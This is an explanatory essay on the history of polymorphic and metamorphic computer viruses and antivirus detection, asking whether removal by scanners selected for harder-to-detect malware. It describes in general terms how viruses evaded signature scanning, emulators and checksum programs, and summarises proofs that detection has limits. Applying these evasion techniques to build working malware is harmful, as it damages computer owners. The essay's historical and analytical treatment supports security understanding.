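# Polymorphic Malware and Antivirus Software: Did Removal Select for Persistence?

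## What would it mean for removal to select for persistence?

Malware is any program written to act against the interests of the computer's owner. A virus is malware that copies itself by attaching to other programs, disks or documents. Antivirus software has removed the malware it could recognise since the late 1980s, and the malware still in circulation has since become harder to recognise. Selection could produce this trend, because removing the conspicuous members of a population for long enough leaves mostly inconspicuous ones. But the people who write malware can also see what happens to it and change their methods, which could have produced the same trend with very little evolution in the biologist's sense. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of how viruses and scanners work, and a fairly exact definition of selection.

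### Viruses and scanners

In *Computer Viruses*, the computer scientist Fred Cohen (1987) gave an early formal definition of a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting "a possibly evolved copy of itself" into them. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, described how the most common kind works. The virus, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes of machine code, adds itself to the beginning or end of a host program and changes the host's startup information so that the viral code runs first. When the user opens the program, the virus infects another program in the same way and then passes control to the host, which runs as usual. About the only visible sign is that the file has grown. Some viruses stay in the computer's memory after the host program closes and infect whatever program the user opens next. Others occupy the boot sector, the part of a disk that the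 computer reads when it starts, or spread as macros, which are small scripts inside documents and spreadsheets.

A strain is all the copies descended from one released virus without further human editing. *Fighting Computer Viruses* (1997), by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues at IBM, put the number of strains at more than 10,000, with about six new ones a day. Most of them barely spread. IBM had been logging virus incidents among several hundred thousand of its corporate customers' PCs since 1990, and only about 5 percent of the known viruses had ever turned up there, many of them only once. Ten viruses accounted for two thirds of all incidents. A virus is "in the wild" if it has been found spreading on users' machines, rather than only in collections.

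A scanner searches files, boot sectors and memory for signatures, which are short sequences of bytes that identify known strains. Kephart and colleagues gave the usual length as 16 to 30 bytes, out of the several thousand in a complete virus. IBM's software chose signatures automatically. It measured how often short byte sequences occurred in a large set of legitimate programs, then picked from each new virus the sequence least likely to occur in a legitimate program. Once customers have the new signature, their scanners find every copy that contains those bytes.

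When the scanner finds a copy, the antivirus program either erases the infected file or follows instructions for cutting out the viral code and restoring the original. Repair is often possible because a virus has to leave its host mostly intact to go unnoticed. Either way, that copy can't infect anything else, so removal is equivalent to death. Which copies are removed depends on the couple of dozen bytes that the scanner checks.

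### Conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of what selection requires. He wrote that a population evolves by natural selection while its members differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith refined this account in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), pointing out that reproductive success need not itself be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success after that. The working list of requirements is therefore replication, heritable variation (differences that a copy passes on to its own copies), and differences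 in reproductive success that correlate with that variation.

Weeding is an everyday example. Barnyard grass usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems, which makes it easy to spot in a rice paddy. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* (2019) describes a genetic study of a second form, which grows upright, has green stems and looks very much like rice. Farmers along the Yangtze weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. Plants that looked slightly more like rice set more seed, and their offspring inherited the look. By about 1,000 years ago the rice-like form had emerged without anyone breeding it on purpose. This would not have happened if all the weeds had looked alike, if the soil rather than the seed had determined their looks, or if the farmers had pulled up plants at random.

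It would also have failed if the surviving plants had set no seed. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he treats such culling as only part of selection. Similarly, if a scanner cleans an office's computers and misses a few malicious programs, the remaining malware is harder to detect, on average, than the malware that was there before. But nothing has evolved, because the remaining programs have not yet made copies.

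How soon they make them matters too, and the standard way to account for this is a growth factor per unit of time, λ, which solves the equation

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

where the sum runs over ages x, l(x) is the chance of reaching age x, and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. Godfrey-Smith works through two types in which every individual splits into two, one type after a day and the other after two days. The fast type has λ = 2 and the slow type has λ = √2, about 1.41, so the fast type takes over. Now suppose these are two strains of a virus, and a scanner catches half of the fast strain's copies before they are a day old and none of the slow strain's. For the fast strain l(1) drops from 1 to 0.5, which brings λ down to 1. It stops growing while the slow strain carries on at 1.41. A scanner can in this way reverse the order of two strains without eliminating either, and being hard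 to find can be worth more than copying quickly.

### Selecting what nobody wants

Artificial selection is selection in which people decide which individuals reproduce. Charles Darwin noticed that they often do this without a plan. *Selection by Man* (1868), a chapter of his book on domestic animals and plants, calls selection methodical when a breeder works toward a standard fixed in advance. It calls selection unconscious when people go about "preserving the most valued and destroying the less valued individuals" with no thought of altering the breed. Darwin considered the boundary between the two blurred. *The Origin of Species* (1859) gives the example of a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. He has no wish to change the breed, but over centuries people like him change it a good deal. Darwin also cites two flocks of Leicester sheep, both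 bred pure from the same stock for more than fifty years, that ended up looking like different varieties although neither owner had intended it.

Some of this selection works purely by removal. Darwin writes that once a plant variety is well established, seed-raisers stop picking out the best plants and simply pull up the "rogues", the ones that deviate from the standard. An antivirus company chooses what to remove just as deliberately, but unlike the seed-raiser, who wants to keep the remaining plants, it wants no malware to be left. The traits it ends up favouring are whichever ones caused it to miss some malware. Hand weeding and spraying work the same way. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science*, a review of weed genetics, treats crops as the intended result of selection in farmers' fields and weeds as the unintended one, with herbicide resistance as the more pressing modern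 case.

For removal to select for persistence, the scanner must find some variants more easily than others. It hardly matters whether we call this natural or artificial selection, a distinction that Godfrey-Smith says has no theoretical importance within biology. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a thesis on computer simulations of competing populations, discusses disengagement, in which one side outperforms the other so thoroughly that individuals on the losing side all score the same. Selection pressure then disappears and the populations drift. Likewise, removal can't select for persistence within a strain if the scanner catches every copy, which ends the strain, or none, which puts no pressure on it.

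If all copies of an ordinary virus strain are identical, a signature that catches one catches all of them, so removal can favour one strain over another but not some copies within a strain over others. Selection within a strain requires copies that differ in something the scanner checks. Copies of a polymorphic virus do, because the virus encrypts its body and builds a different-looking decryption routine for each new copy. These differences can accumulate only if they carry over to the next copy.

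### Persistence of what?

Host persistence is a program's ability to stay on one machine through restarts and cleaning. A boot-sector virus that has infected a hard disk has it because the virus loads into memory again every time the computer restarts. A virus that exists only in memory has much less of it, since a reboot clears the virus, as Spafford notes.

Strain persistence is the continued presence of a strain in the population of machines. Kephart and colleagues saw it in IBM's incident records. A successful virus typically spread for a year or so, levelled off, and then kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, although some later declined almost to nothing. Individual infections need not last long to sustain such a plateau, as long as new ones replace those that users clean up.

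Trait persistence is the continued use of a technique in new programs after the strain that introduced it has gone. Virus writers often build new viruses from key parts of old ones, so much so that IBM could recognise dozens of distinct viruses with a single 20-byte "family signature". A piece of code or an idea can outlive every strain that used it.

Host, strain and trait persistence can each occur without the others. A strain can last for years while no single infection survives a week, provided each one reaches another machine first. Boot viruses were very good at staying on the machines they infected, but their numbers fell steeply once Windows 95 became common, because most of them could not spread under it. A technique can also appear in more and more new programs even as each program lasts a shorter time than the one before. Host persistence is therefore measured by time on a machine,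 strain persistence by prevalence over months or years, and trait persistence by the share of new programs using the technique. A report that a piece of malware survived a reinstallation of the operating system is good evidence about that program on that computer, but it has no bearing on whether the strain is spreading or whether anyone has copied the technique.

### Two routes to the same result

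Persistence of any of these kinds could increase in two ways. In the first, copies vary, antivirus software removes some of them, and the survivors multiply, without anyone having to understand the process. In the second, people see which programs survive and write the next one accordingly. Antivirus software still removes programs in this case, but its main effect is to inform the people who write them.

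For most of this history, the second route is the obvious candidate. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) puts the number of new malicious programs in 2007 at more than 700,000, all of them, as far as the authors knew, written by human engineers. The same paper has an example that points toward the first route. Random damage to a nonessential part of one copy of the CIH virus left it able to replicate, but most scanners no longer recognised it. Chance can therefore produce a variant that escapes detection, but one such copy does not establish that its descendants displaced the undamaged kind, or that such accidents accumulated.

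The first route may not be the only one that counts as selection. Lewontin's conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, and he explicitly allows cultural inheritance, which would cover one programmer copying another. Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection can act on variation that is already directed toward what works, though selection may then explain less. That qualification is central here. If a virus writer studies a scanner, devises a disguise that defeats it and releases the result, the disguise is effective before any scanner in the wild has removed anything. The writer's foresight explains why the technique exists, although later removals may determine how widely it spreads.

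The two routes, blind variation and deliberate changes by virus writers, should leave different traces. Blind variation should produce small, mostly pointless differences within a strain, with later copies descending from the altered ones. A writer can copy a whole block of code from an unrelated virus or add a complete feature in one step. Without virus writers, only the first route would remain open, for as long as copies kept varying and spreading.

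### An experiment without controls

Nearly four decades of scanning and removal are something like an unplanned experiment on whether removal selects for persistence. Bond and Kamil (2002) ran a planned experiment on the same question with birds. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, four blue jays hunted for digital moths on computer screens. The moths had virtual chromosomes, and those the jays found were much less likely to reproduce. Bond and Kamil ran three separate lines of 200 moths for 100 generations each, all from the same starting population. They also ran control lines that the jays never saw. Some of these had no selection at all, and in others a formula favoured hard-to-find moths regardless of how common their pattern was.

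The hunted moths became harder to find. An index of how well they blended into the background rose from 0.47 to an average of 0.60 over the last five generations. But the index also rose in the lines with no selection, because the starting population happened to be slightly more conspicuous than the level those lines tended to drift toward. Bond and Kamil could separate the jays' effect from this drift only by comparing the hunted lines with the unselected ones. All three hunted lines finished significantly higher, which showed that the jays had an effect beyond drift.

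The history of malware offers no such comparison, because there is no parallel population of PCs with the same users and operating systems but no antivirus software. Barnyard grass has at least a rough one. The common form is a major weed in the United States, but the rice mimic never became widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main American rice region. Kenneth Olsen, one of the biologists on the study, suspects that this is because American farmers use machines and do not weed by eye. He offers this as speculation, and the two regions differ in other ways, but no one has even this rough a comparison for viruses.

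The treatment kept changing as well. Bond and Kamil gave their jays 30 days with the original moths between runs to restore a baseline, and the birds still became more accurate from one run to the next. Antivirus companies never went back to a baseline. Operating systems changed at the same time, which is why *On the cusp of evolutionary change* (2013), an article in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin, calls the contest a three-way match between virus, antivirus and operating system. The operating system could matter more than the scanner. Viruses that infect program files became far less common after 1992, and Kephart and colleagues attribute this to Windows 3.1, which crashed readily when a typical file virus was present. Users then got rid of the virus somehow, sometimes by wiping the disk, whether or not they knew they had one. This removal may well have selected for something, but the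 trait it selected against was crashing Windows, which had nothing to do with signatures.

The hardest problem is that undetected programs go uncounted. IBM's figures were good for their time, but they include only incidents that somebody noticed. Better scanning can't completely close this gap, because Cohen proved that virus detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. For any detector, a programmer can write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the verdict is "clean", so either verdict is wrong. Real scanners do well enough on real malware, but nobody can certify that a count is complete, and the missing programs are not a random sample. If removal favours programs that scanners fail to find, those programs are also the most likely to be missing from the data. Even after a strain is found,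 incident records may not show its age, so one that spread unseen for two years can look the same as one released that week.

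## How did detection and self-altering code change in answer to each other?

A signature scanner works only if every copy of a virus contains the same bytes and the scanner looks in the right part of the file. From the late 1980s, virus writers removed both conditions, and antivirus companies found other regularities to rely on. Both sides made these changes deliberately, in response to each other's products. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, attributed the growing sophistication of viruses at least partly to the antivirus companies, one of which, Symantec, employed him. As products caught up with the latest viruses, virus writers looked for new ways to hide the next ones.

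### Searching in the right place

The first scanners searched every byte of every program file for every signature. That was practical while there were few viruses, but searching hundreds of kilobytes for hundreds of signatures was very slow on a 4.77-megahertz PC. Most viruses were short and sat at one end of the host program, so a scanner could read less than 8 kilobytes of each file and still find the vast majority.

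Entry-point scanning narrowed the search further. A program's entry point is the first instruction the computer carries out when the user opens the program. Nachenberg explains the idea with a notepad that lists five steps for sending a fax, starting with "Insert document in fax machine" on line 1. A virus replaces line 1 with "Skip to step 6" and writes its own instructions from line 6 onward, followed by the original line 1. Whoever follows the notepad now carries out the virus's instructions first and then sends the fax as usual. An entry-point scanner starts at line 1, follows the jump to line 6 and searches for signatures there.

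This made scanning much faster, but it worked only on viruses that took control at the start of the program. In 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer who called himself Dark Avenger released Commander Bomber, a virus whose position in the file was unpredictable. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, a chapter of a history by the antivirus company Dr Solomon's, scanners then had to return to searching whole files or find a more sophisticated way to locate the virus.

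### Encrypting the body

Encryption disguises the code that a signature would match. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a decryptor, the small routine that unscrambles the body before it runs. Each time the virus infects another program, it encrypts a fresh copy of the body, usually with a new key. Cascade was one of the first DOS viruses to do this.

Nachenberg extends the notepad example with a letter-shift cipher. Line 6 is now an instruction to shift every letter from line 7 onward back by one. The word "VIRUS" appears as "WJSVT" in this notepad and as "XKTWU" in a second infected notepad, where the shift is two, so a search for "VIRUS" fails in both. But line 6, which acts as the decryptor, has to stay in plain language so that the reader can follow it, and it is the same in both notepads except for the size of the shift. A virus writer can encrypt the decryptor too,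 but then the virus needs another decryptor in front of it, and the outermost one always has to be readable.

Antivirus companies therefore took their signatures from the decryptor. Nachenberg reports that most decryptors had at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and that many researchers could name the strain just by looking at one. But a short signature is more likely to turn up in an innocent program or match the wrong strain, which can lead the antivirus program to apply the wrong repair. To confirm a match, scanners began "x-raying" the file, trying a few simple ways to undo the encryption and checking whether a known virus body came out. For the notepad, there are only 25 shifts to try. Many real viruses also used ciphers that were easy to undo, so the check often succeeded.

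### Varying the decryptor

The decryptor was now the only visible constant, and virus writers began to vary it. In a modest form of this, called oligomorphic code, the virus chooses among a limited number of decryptors, so a scanner can in principle store a signature for each. Whale, a huge 1990 virus that mostly crashed the computers it ran on, took some researchers weeks to analyze. Yet a couple of dozen search strings were enough to detect it, according to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, another chapter of the Dr Solomon's history.

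Memorial, a virus for Windows 95, could build 96 different decryptors. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) describes detecting the virus by its decryptors as possible but impractical. Most products decrypted the body instead, but some that Ször and Ferrie tested still missed copies, because only careful manual analysis of the generator revealed every form it could produce.

Memorial appeared years after DOS viruses with far more variable decryptors. When 32-bit Windows replaced DOS in the mid-1990s, virus writers had to learn to infect the new kind of program file before they could do much to disguise the infection, and Ször and Ferrie write that this set them back years. The order in which techniques appeared therefore depended on the operating system as well as the scanners.

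A polymorphic virus goes further and generates a new decryptor for each copy. The programmer Mark Washburn, who claimed to be a genuine virus researcher, produced the first one, 1260, by modifying an older virus called Vienna. Fridrik Skulason analyzed it for Virus Bulletin (1990). Its decryptor had only eight working instructions. The virus scattered a random selection of instructions that didn't affect the decryption among them, and reordered the working instructions where the order made no difference. On the notepad, line 6 might become "Sharpen a pencil. Starting at line 7, shift each letter back by one. Look out of the window." A reader who follows this gets the same result, but the line looks different in each notepad.

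Skulason found that the longest sequence common to all copies of 1260 was three bytes, though the Dr Solomon's history puts it at two. A month later, in Virus Bulletin, Peter Lammer gave ten bytes as the practical minimum for a search pattern and recommended sixteen. There are about 16.8 million possible three-byte sequences, so in random data a given one turns up about once every 17 megabytes. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible sixteen-byte sequences, so a chance match is far less likely. Programs aren't random data, but a three-byte signature would still produce constant false alarms.

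But infected files had other features in common. Each began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before its end, had a timestamp with the seconds field set to 62, and contained the eight working instructions within the first 39 bytes of viral code. Lammer proposed calling such a collection of features the virus's "identity".

The odd timestamp let the virus recognise files it had already infected. A virus that can't do this will infect the same file again and again until the file's growth reveals the infection. Lammer noticed that a virus writer could choose a mark that many uninfected programs also carry. This would make the virus much harder to find, but it would also reproduce less, because it would mistake those programs for infected ones and leave them alone.

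Lammer expected more sophisticated successors to 1260 to push virus-specific scanning "past the limits of practicability". This was too pessimistic, but scanning did become harder. A search string was no longer enough, so vendors had to write a procedure that checked whether the start of the viral code could be one of the possible decryptors. Many couldn't do this, because they had been taking their search strings from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or competitors' products. Two years later, many products still failed to detect Washburn's viruses. False alarms also became more common, since a procedure that accepts many forms of code will sometimes accept a harmless one.

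Washburn's viruses did not spread well enough to test the scanners on users' machines, but Tequila, a Swiss virus that got loose in April 1991, did. *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, from the same history, reports that the first few scanners detected it by May, but the major ones did not all detect it reliably until September.

Detecting most copies of a virus isn't enough to remove it. The history describes a scanner that misses 1 percent of infected files. The user cleans up the rest, the virus spreads again from the missed files, and the scanner then misses those files plus 1 percent of the new infections. After enough rounds, the only infected files left are ones the scanner can't detect, and the user believes the virus is gone. The missed files accumulate because nothing removes them, which doesn't require them to pass on their ability to evade detection. If the virus generates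 each decryptor at random, the scanner will still catch 99 percent of the copies made by a missed file.

In January 1992 Dark Avenger released a mutation engine as a separate module that other writers could attach to their own viruses. A mutation engine is the part of a polymorphic virus that generates the decryptors. He uploaded his engine to bulletin boards, the dial-up file exchanges of the time, with instructions and a sample virus. In an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, he called the engine "far from perfect" but "good enough to show the idea".

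*The Shape Shifters*, a 1993 tutorial in Virus Bulletin, put the number of forms the engine could produce in the billions. According to the tutorial, an experienced analyst could spot an infected file by glancing at a listing of its code, but writing a program that did so reliably was very hard. The better antivirus companies quickly shipped a detector that found 90 to 99 percent of copies, then one that found them all. In tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev, which Ször and Ferrie cite, most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10 percent.

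The engine's weakness was that many viruses could share it. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus firm Certus, found he could detect these viruses by looking for traces of the engine rather than the virus attached to it. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) quotes Alan Solomon, a British researcher who had also cracked the engine, as saying it was "not a threat", although he called polymorphic viruses in general "a major pain". Virus writers soon realised that a scanner that detected one virus built with the engine would easily detect the rest, and only a dozen or two such viruses appeared.

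Polymorphism also had drawbacks for the virus. Nachenberg stresses that these viruses do not mutate in the biological sense, because random changes would most likely make the program crash its host and reveal itself. The engine has to assemble decryptors that look random but still work, and most engines were far more complex than the viruses they served. However, a complete polymorphic virus could be small. *1993 Polymorphics and Engines* reports that a member of the virus-writing group Trident released one of only 444 bytes in 1993.

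### Running the suspect in a simulated computer

Under the encryption, every copy of a polymorphic virus still had the same body, which the virus had to decrypt in order to run. Emulation takes advantage of this by running the suspect file from its entry point in a simulated computer, where it can't damage the real machine. If the file is infected, the decryptor runs, and at intervals the scanner searches the parts of simulated memory that the program has changed for ordinary signatures. The virus decrypts its own body, so the scanner doesn't have to, however complicated the cipher is. Because the scanner sees the decrypted body, it can also tell strains apart, and it raises fewer false alarms than a procedure that judges decryptors by their appearance.

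Several companies added emulation to their scanners in the mid-1990s, and Nachenberg thought this had changed how much work each side had to do. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, while a researcher with an emulator could detect the resulting virus in minutes or hours. Ször and Ferrie made a similar comparison, putting the researcher's time at a few minutes to a few days, and added that bugs often kept such a virus from spreading at all.

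These estimates come from engineers at a company that sold emulating scanners, and they leave out the cost of building the emulator and the extra scanning time for every customer. The advantage was probably still real, because one emulator worked against many engines, while anyone who wrote a new engine had to start over.

Virus writers could exploit the extra scanning time. Most files on most computers are clean, so the emulator needs a rule for when to give up on a file. Nachenberg writes that running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no ordinary user would wait that long. An emulator that stopped after 15 instructions could miss a virus whose decryptor began with padding. He compares the problem of when to stop to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish. In 1997 antivirus researchers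 had no agreed solution, and each product used its own rules.

Some viruses outlasted the time limit. Bistro, a Windows virus of 2000, sometimes placed a block of pointless code ahead of its own instructions that could repeat millions of times before the viral code ran. Crypto's decryptor had to break the virus's own encryption by brute force. The user encounters this delay when opening an infected program. To detect such viruses reliably, a scanner has to allow for a similar delay in every file it checks, including clean ones.

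Other viruses exploited differences between the simulated computer and a real one. Nachenberg describes a hypothetical virus written for the 80286 processor that an emulator of the later 80486 might not run correctly. Emulating each of about 20 kinds of processor in turn would make the scanner too slow to use. Ször and Ferrie mention real viruses that replicated only on certain days or only with an active internet connection, so an emulator that did not reproduce those conditions would detect nothing suspicious. They expected some viruses to escape every emulator, so researchers would have to write specific detectors for them.

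Most of these tricks also limited the virus. Code for the 80286 would not work on an 80486, and a virus that replicated only on weekdays had two fewer days a week to spread.

### Rewriting the whole body

Emulation works against polymorphic viruses because every copy decrypts to the same body in memory. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body, including the engine that does the rewriting, while keeping its function. It therefore needs no decryptor and has no constant body for emulation to expose.

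The early examples varied in how thoroughly they did this. Regswap, from December 1998, kept the same instructions and changed only which processor registers they used, so a signature with wildcards, which leave some positions open, could still match it. Apparition carried its own source code. When it found a compiler on the infected machine, it added or removed junk in the source and compiled a new version of itself. Ször and Ferrie thought it fortunate that this virus never became a major problem, since the method would be more dangerous on systems such as Linux, where compilers usually come with the operating system.

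The BadBoy and Ghost viruses shuffled the order of their subroutines. BadBoy had eight, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, and Ghost had ten, which can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800. Ordinary search strings could still detect both viruses, because the code inside each subroutine stayed the same. The number of forms a virus can take is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to detect, since even a virus with millions of forms is easy to find if they all share one sufficiently long and unusual stretch of code.

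Evol and Zperm, both from 2000, left scanners much less constant code to match. Evol changed even the numerical constants in its code, so signatures based on them stopped working after the third generation. Zperm inserted and removed junk instructions and jumps, and sometimes replaced an instruction with an equivalent one. It never reassembled a constant body, so search strings failed in memory as well as in files.

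Zmist, by a Russian virus writer known as Zombie, hid inside its host in a new way. It split a program into individual instructions, moved some of them, inserted its own code in the gaps and corrected every reference this broke. Ször and Ferrie called it one of the most complex binary viruses ever written and saw no crashes when they replicated it in tests. Zmist did not change the host's entry point, so an entry-point scanner found no jump to follow. It usually also encrypted its body and scattered the pieces of a polymorphic decryptor through the host's code.

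This concealment had drawbacks. Because Zmist sat at a random place in the host's instructions, the host sometimes never reached it, and the virus never ran. It needed 32 megabytes of working memory and would not start on a computer with less than 16 megabytes installed. It also skipped files of 448 kilobytes or more, and any program in which it could not clearly tell code from data. Rewriting its own body was slow, so it did this only once on each machine, which made copies on the same computer more alike than copies on different computers.

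Ször and Ferrie describe several ways of detecting such viruses. One is to check the file's structure. An encrypted Zmist infection makes the program's data section at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory but not on disk. Harmless compressed programs often have the same property, so this test alone produces false alarms. A more exact method separates the code into individual instructions, ignores the junk and the jumps, and checks whether the rest occur in the virus's characteristic order. For ACG, an older metamorphic DOS virus, the scanner could run the code in an emulator and look for particular values when the virus called the operating system.

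These methods work, but they are slow. Ször and Ferrie estimated that detecting a single virus known only from collections could make a scanner 5 to 15 percent slower. Customers would have the slower scanner even if they never encountered the virus.

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2002) singled out a newer virus, Simile, as very difficult to identify. He lists three ways such viruses disguise themselves: they encrypt the body with a changing key, constantly change the form of the decryptor, and use a metamorphic engine to add, remove, reorder and substitute instructions throughout the body. Removing instructions is as important as adding them, because a virus that only added junk would grow with every generation.

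### Looking at behaviour and reputation

All of these scanners try to recognise code. Antivirus companies also tried to detect malware without recognising its code, by watching for changes to files or for suspicious actions.

A checksum program stores a number calculated from the contents of each file and raises an alarm if the number later changes. Lammer pointed out in 1990 that such programs would catch 1260 and its more sophisticated successors, since they all had to modify the files they infected. But some viruses could evade the check. Number of the Beast, while active in memory, intercepted attempts to read an infected program and supplied the original contents, so users had to restart from a clean disk before they could trust the result. Starship infected files only as the user copied them from the hard disk to a floppy, so the files on the hard disk never changed, and a checksum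 program on the next computer would record the infected copy as normal.

Behaviour monitors in 1990 typically intercepted requests to the operating system, such as disk writes, and looked for suspicious ones. A few viruses already bypassed the monitor by calling the original system routines directly. Skulason thought programmers could still write a monitor to stop these viruses, but that it would be more complicated.

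Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, anticipated this contest. A monitor needs a limit on how much unusual activity it allows, and a virus writer who knows the limit can stay below it. Cohen still thought a well-chosen limit might slow an undetected virus without disrupting legitimate work. Slower reproduction matters for selection because it can reduce a strain's numbers even if no copy is removed.

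Ször and Ferrie noted in 2001 that checksums and behaviour blocking had never become as popular as scanning. Some products combined the approaches by letting a suspected virus replicate on a simulated disk inside the emulator. Ször and Ferrie considered this very effective on DOS, but a convincing simulation of Windows was much harder to build and slower to run.

Reputation-based detection rates a file by how many computers have it, how long it has been in circulation and who published it. A virus that makes every copy unique defeats signatures, but that uniqueness counts against it here because no other computer has reported the same file. The same applies to malware that its distributors repack on their servers for each download. But a new program from a small legitimate developer has no history either, so the scanner risks either flagging it or letting some new malware through.

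### Proofs that detection has limits

Every detection method so far failed on some viruses, and Cohen's proof that virus detection is undecidable shows that this was unavoidable. The proof makes no assumption about how the detector examines a program. It uses a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector is therefore wrong about that program, whether it uses signatures, emulation or a method not yet invented.

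Cohen used the same device to argue that no procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent versions of one evolving virus. Each version runs the supposed decision procedure on the pair, and the two then behave differently if it declares them equivalent and identically if it declares them different. He also argued that watching behaviour does not avoid the problem. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, but it compiles itself only when given certain inputs. A monitor would have to recognise those inputs in advance, which is again detection by appearance.

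Cohen thought a scheme designed for a particular virus could still detect it, though a virus could also be designed to get past a particular scheme. In his example, a virus marks infected programs with 1234567 on the first line. A protective program can refuse to run anything with that mark, but changing the mark to 123456 defeats the check. Several years before there was much of an antivirus industry, Cohen also concluded that if programs can evolve, a virus that is harder to detect is more likely to survive, although he thought the eventual outcome would be unclear in all but the simplest circumstances.

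Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that Cohen was, strictly speaking, too optimistic about particular viruses. They define a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. All the forms of a polymorphic virus therefore count as one virus, and a perfect detector for it must flag every member of the set and nothing else.

Their example, W, contains a replaceable subroutine. When a copy of W runs, it first passes itself to this subroutine. If the subroutine returns "true", the copy stops. Otherwise the copy spreads, replacing the subroutine with a randomly generated program. The subroutine in the original copy always returns "false", so the original always spreads.

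For any possible detector C, the random replacement can produce a copy of W whose subroutine is C. If C returns "true" for this copy, the copy stops and is not part of any virus, so C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "false", the copy spreads, and C has missed it. In an appendix, the virus works through all possible programs in order, so it doesn't need randomness.

Cohen proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, though it may be a different virus for each detector. Chess and White proved that there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong, even if the people who write the detector have a copy and understand it completely. Their result also holds when the detector is allowed to give any answer about programs infected with other viruses.

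Real scanners look for known viruses of limited length, which is an easier task. Spinellis showed that perfect accuracy can still be impractical there by connecting detection to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula with N variables has 2ᴺ combinations, and satisfiability is NP-complete, one of a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

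Spinellis constructs a virus with three parts: a replication function that contains a formula, a flag that starts as false, and a counter that starts at zero. In each generation, the virus reads the binary digits of the counter as values for the variables and evaluates the formula. If the formula is true, the flag becomes true and stays true in all later generations. The counter then goes up by one each generation until it reaches 2ᴺ.

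The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" has two variables, so there are four combinations of values. The formula is false when both variables are false and when only x₀ is true. It is true when only x₁ is true, so the flag becomes true in the third generation. The fourth combination makes the formula false again, but the flag stays true, and the virus ends with a counter of 4.

Suppose a detector must decide whether a program with the same replication function, a true flag and a counter of 2ᴺ is a form of this virus. The program is a form of the virus exactly when some combination satisfies the formula. A detector that always answered correctly and quickly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, so perfect detection of a known mutating virus is at least as hard as satisfiability. Spinellis states the result as NP-completeness.

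### False alarms

These theorems concern detectors that never make a mistake on any possible program, which users do not need, so they do not show that any virus found in the wild is undetectable. Chess and White concede that W would not be a very viable virus, and note that no user would object if a scanner also flagged a nearly identical program that happened not to spread. Spinellis makes the same point about his own construction. A scanner could flag every program with the right replication function, whatever its flag and counter. It would misclassify some programs, but it would run in time proportional to file length, and users would probably accept it.

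Chess and White suggest a more realistic standard. A good detector finds all working copies of a virus, and preferably minor variants, while raising false alarms on almost none of the innocent programs that people actually have. By this standard, a researcher may well be able to detect any given strain, including a metamorphic one, though the theorems rule out a method guaranteed to detect every strain, known and unknown.

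False alarms limited antivirus companies every day. According to the Dr Solomon's history, a false alarm can be as much trouble as a real virus, because the user goes through the same emergency procedures. Nachenberg also complained of false alarms from hand-written detectors for complex mutation engines, whose decryptors were often hard to tell apart from legitimate code.

Spinellis worried that more variable viruses would cause more false alarms by leaving scanners with ever shorter patterns to search for, just as disks were getting bigger. He estimated that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and about 18 billion places on the disk where one could begin, so if the data were random, each pattern would appear about four times on average. A scanner that relied on such a short pattern would report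 a virus on an uninfected disk.

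## Did detection decide which viruses lasted?

If antivirus software decided which viruses lasted, the long-lived ones should have been harder to detect than others, and a common virus should have declined once scanners could find it. Testing this requires counts of infections on real computers, not just laboratory tests of scanners, because a scanner removes a virus only from computers where somebody runs the scanner. The best early counts came from IBM.

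### Which viruses people actually had

IBM's incident records gave the date and place of each incident, the name of the virus and the number of machines infected. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective*, explain why these records also indicate how common infections are in the rest of the world. A virus occasionally enters a company from outside, usually on a diskette. If the company's defences stay the same, the rate at which this happens should be proportional to the number of infected computers elsewhere.

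Kephart and colleagues found that few known viruses ever appeared in these records, and that the successful ones levelled off after about a year. Infections were also uncommon. The 1995 paper reports about one incident per quarter for every thousand PCs in well-prepared companies, a rate that had barely changed for years. The ten most common viruses at that point were all boot viruses, although only about one in ten known DOS viruses was a boot virus.

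White, Kephart and Chess asked whether antivirus software explained this pattern and concluded that it did not. The common viruses had all been known for a long time, and even older products detected them. If scanners had been responsible, all of these viruses should have declined, but boot viruses had become more common while file viruses almost disappeared. They produced antivirus software themselves and admitted they would have liked to credit it. They did find that good software, combined with central handling of incidents, made outbreaks within a company much smaller.

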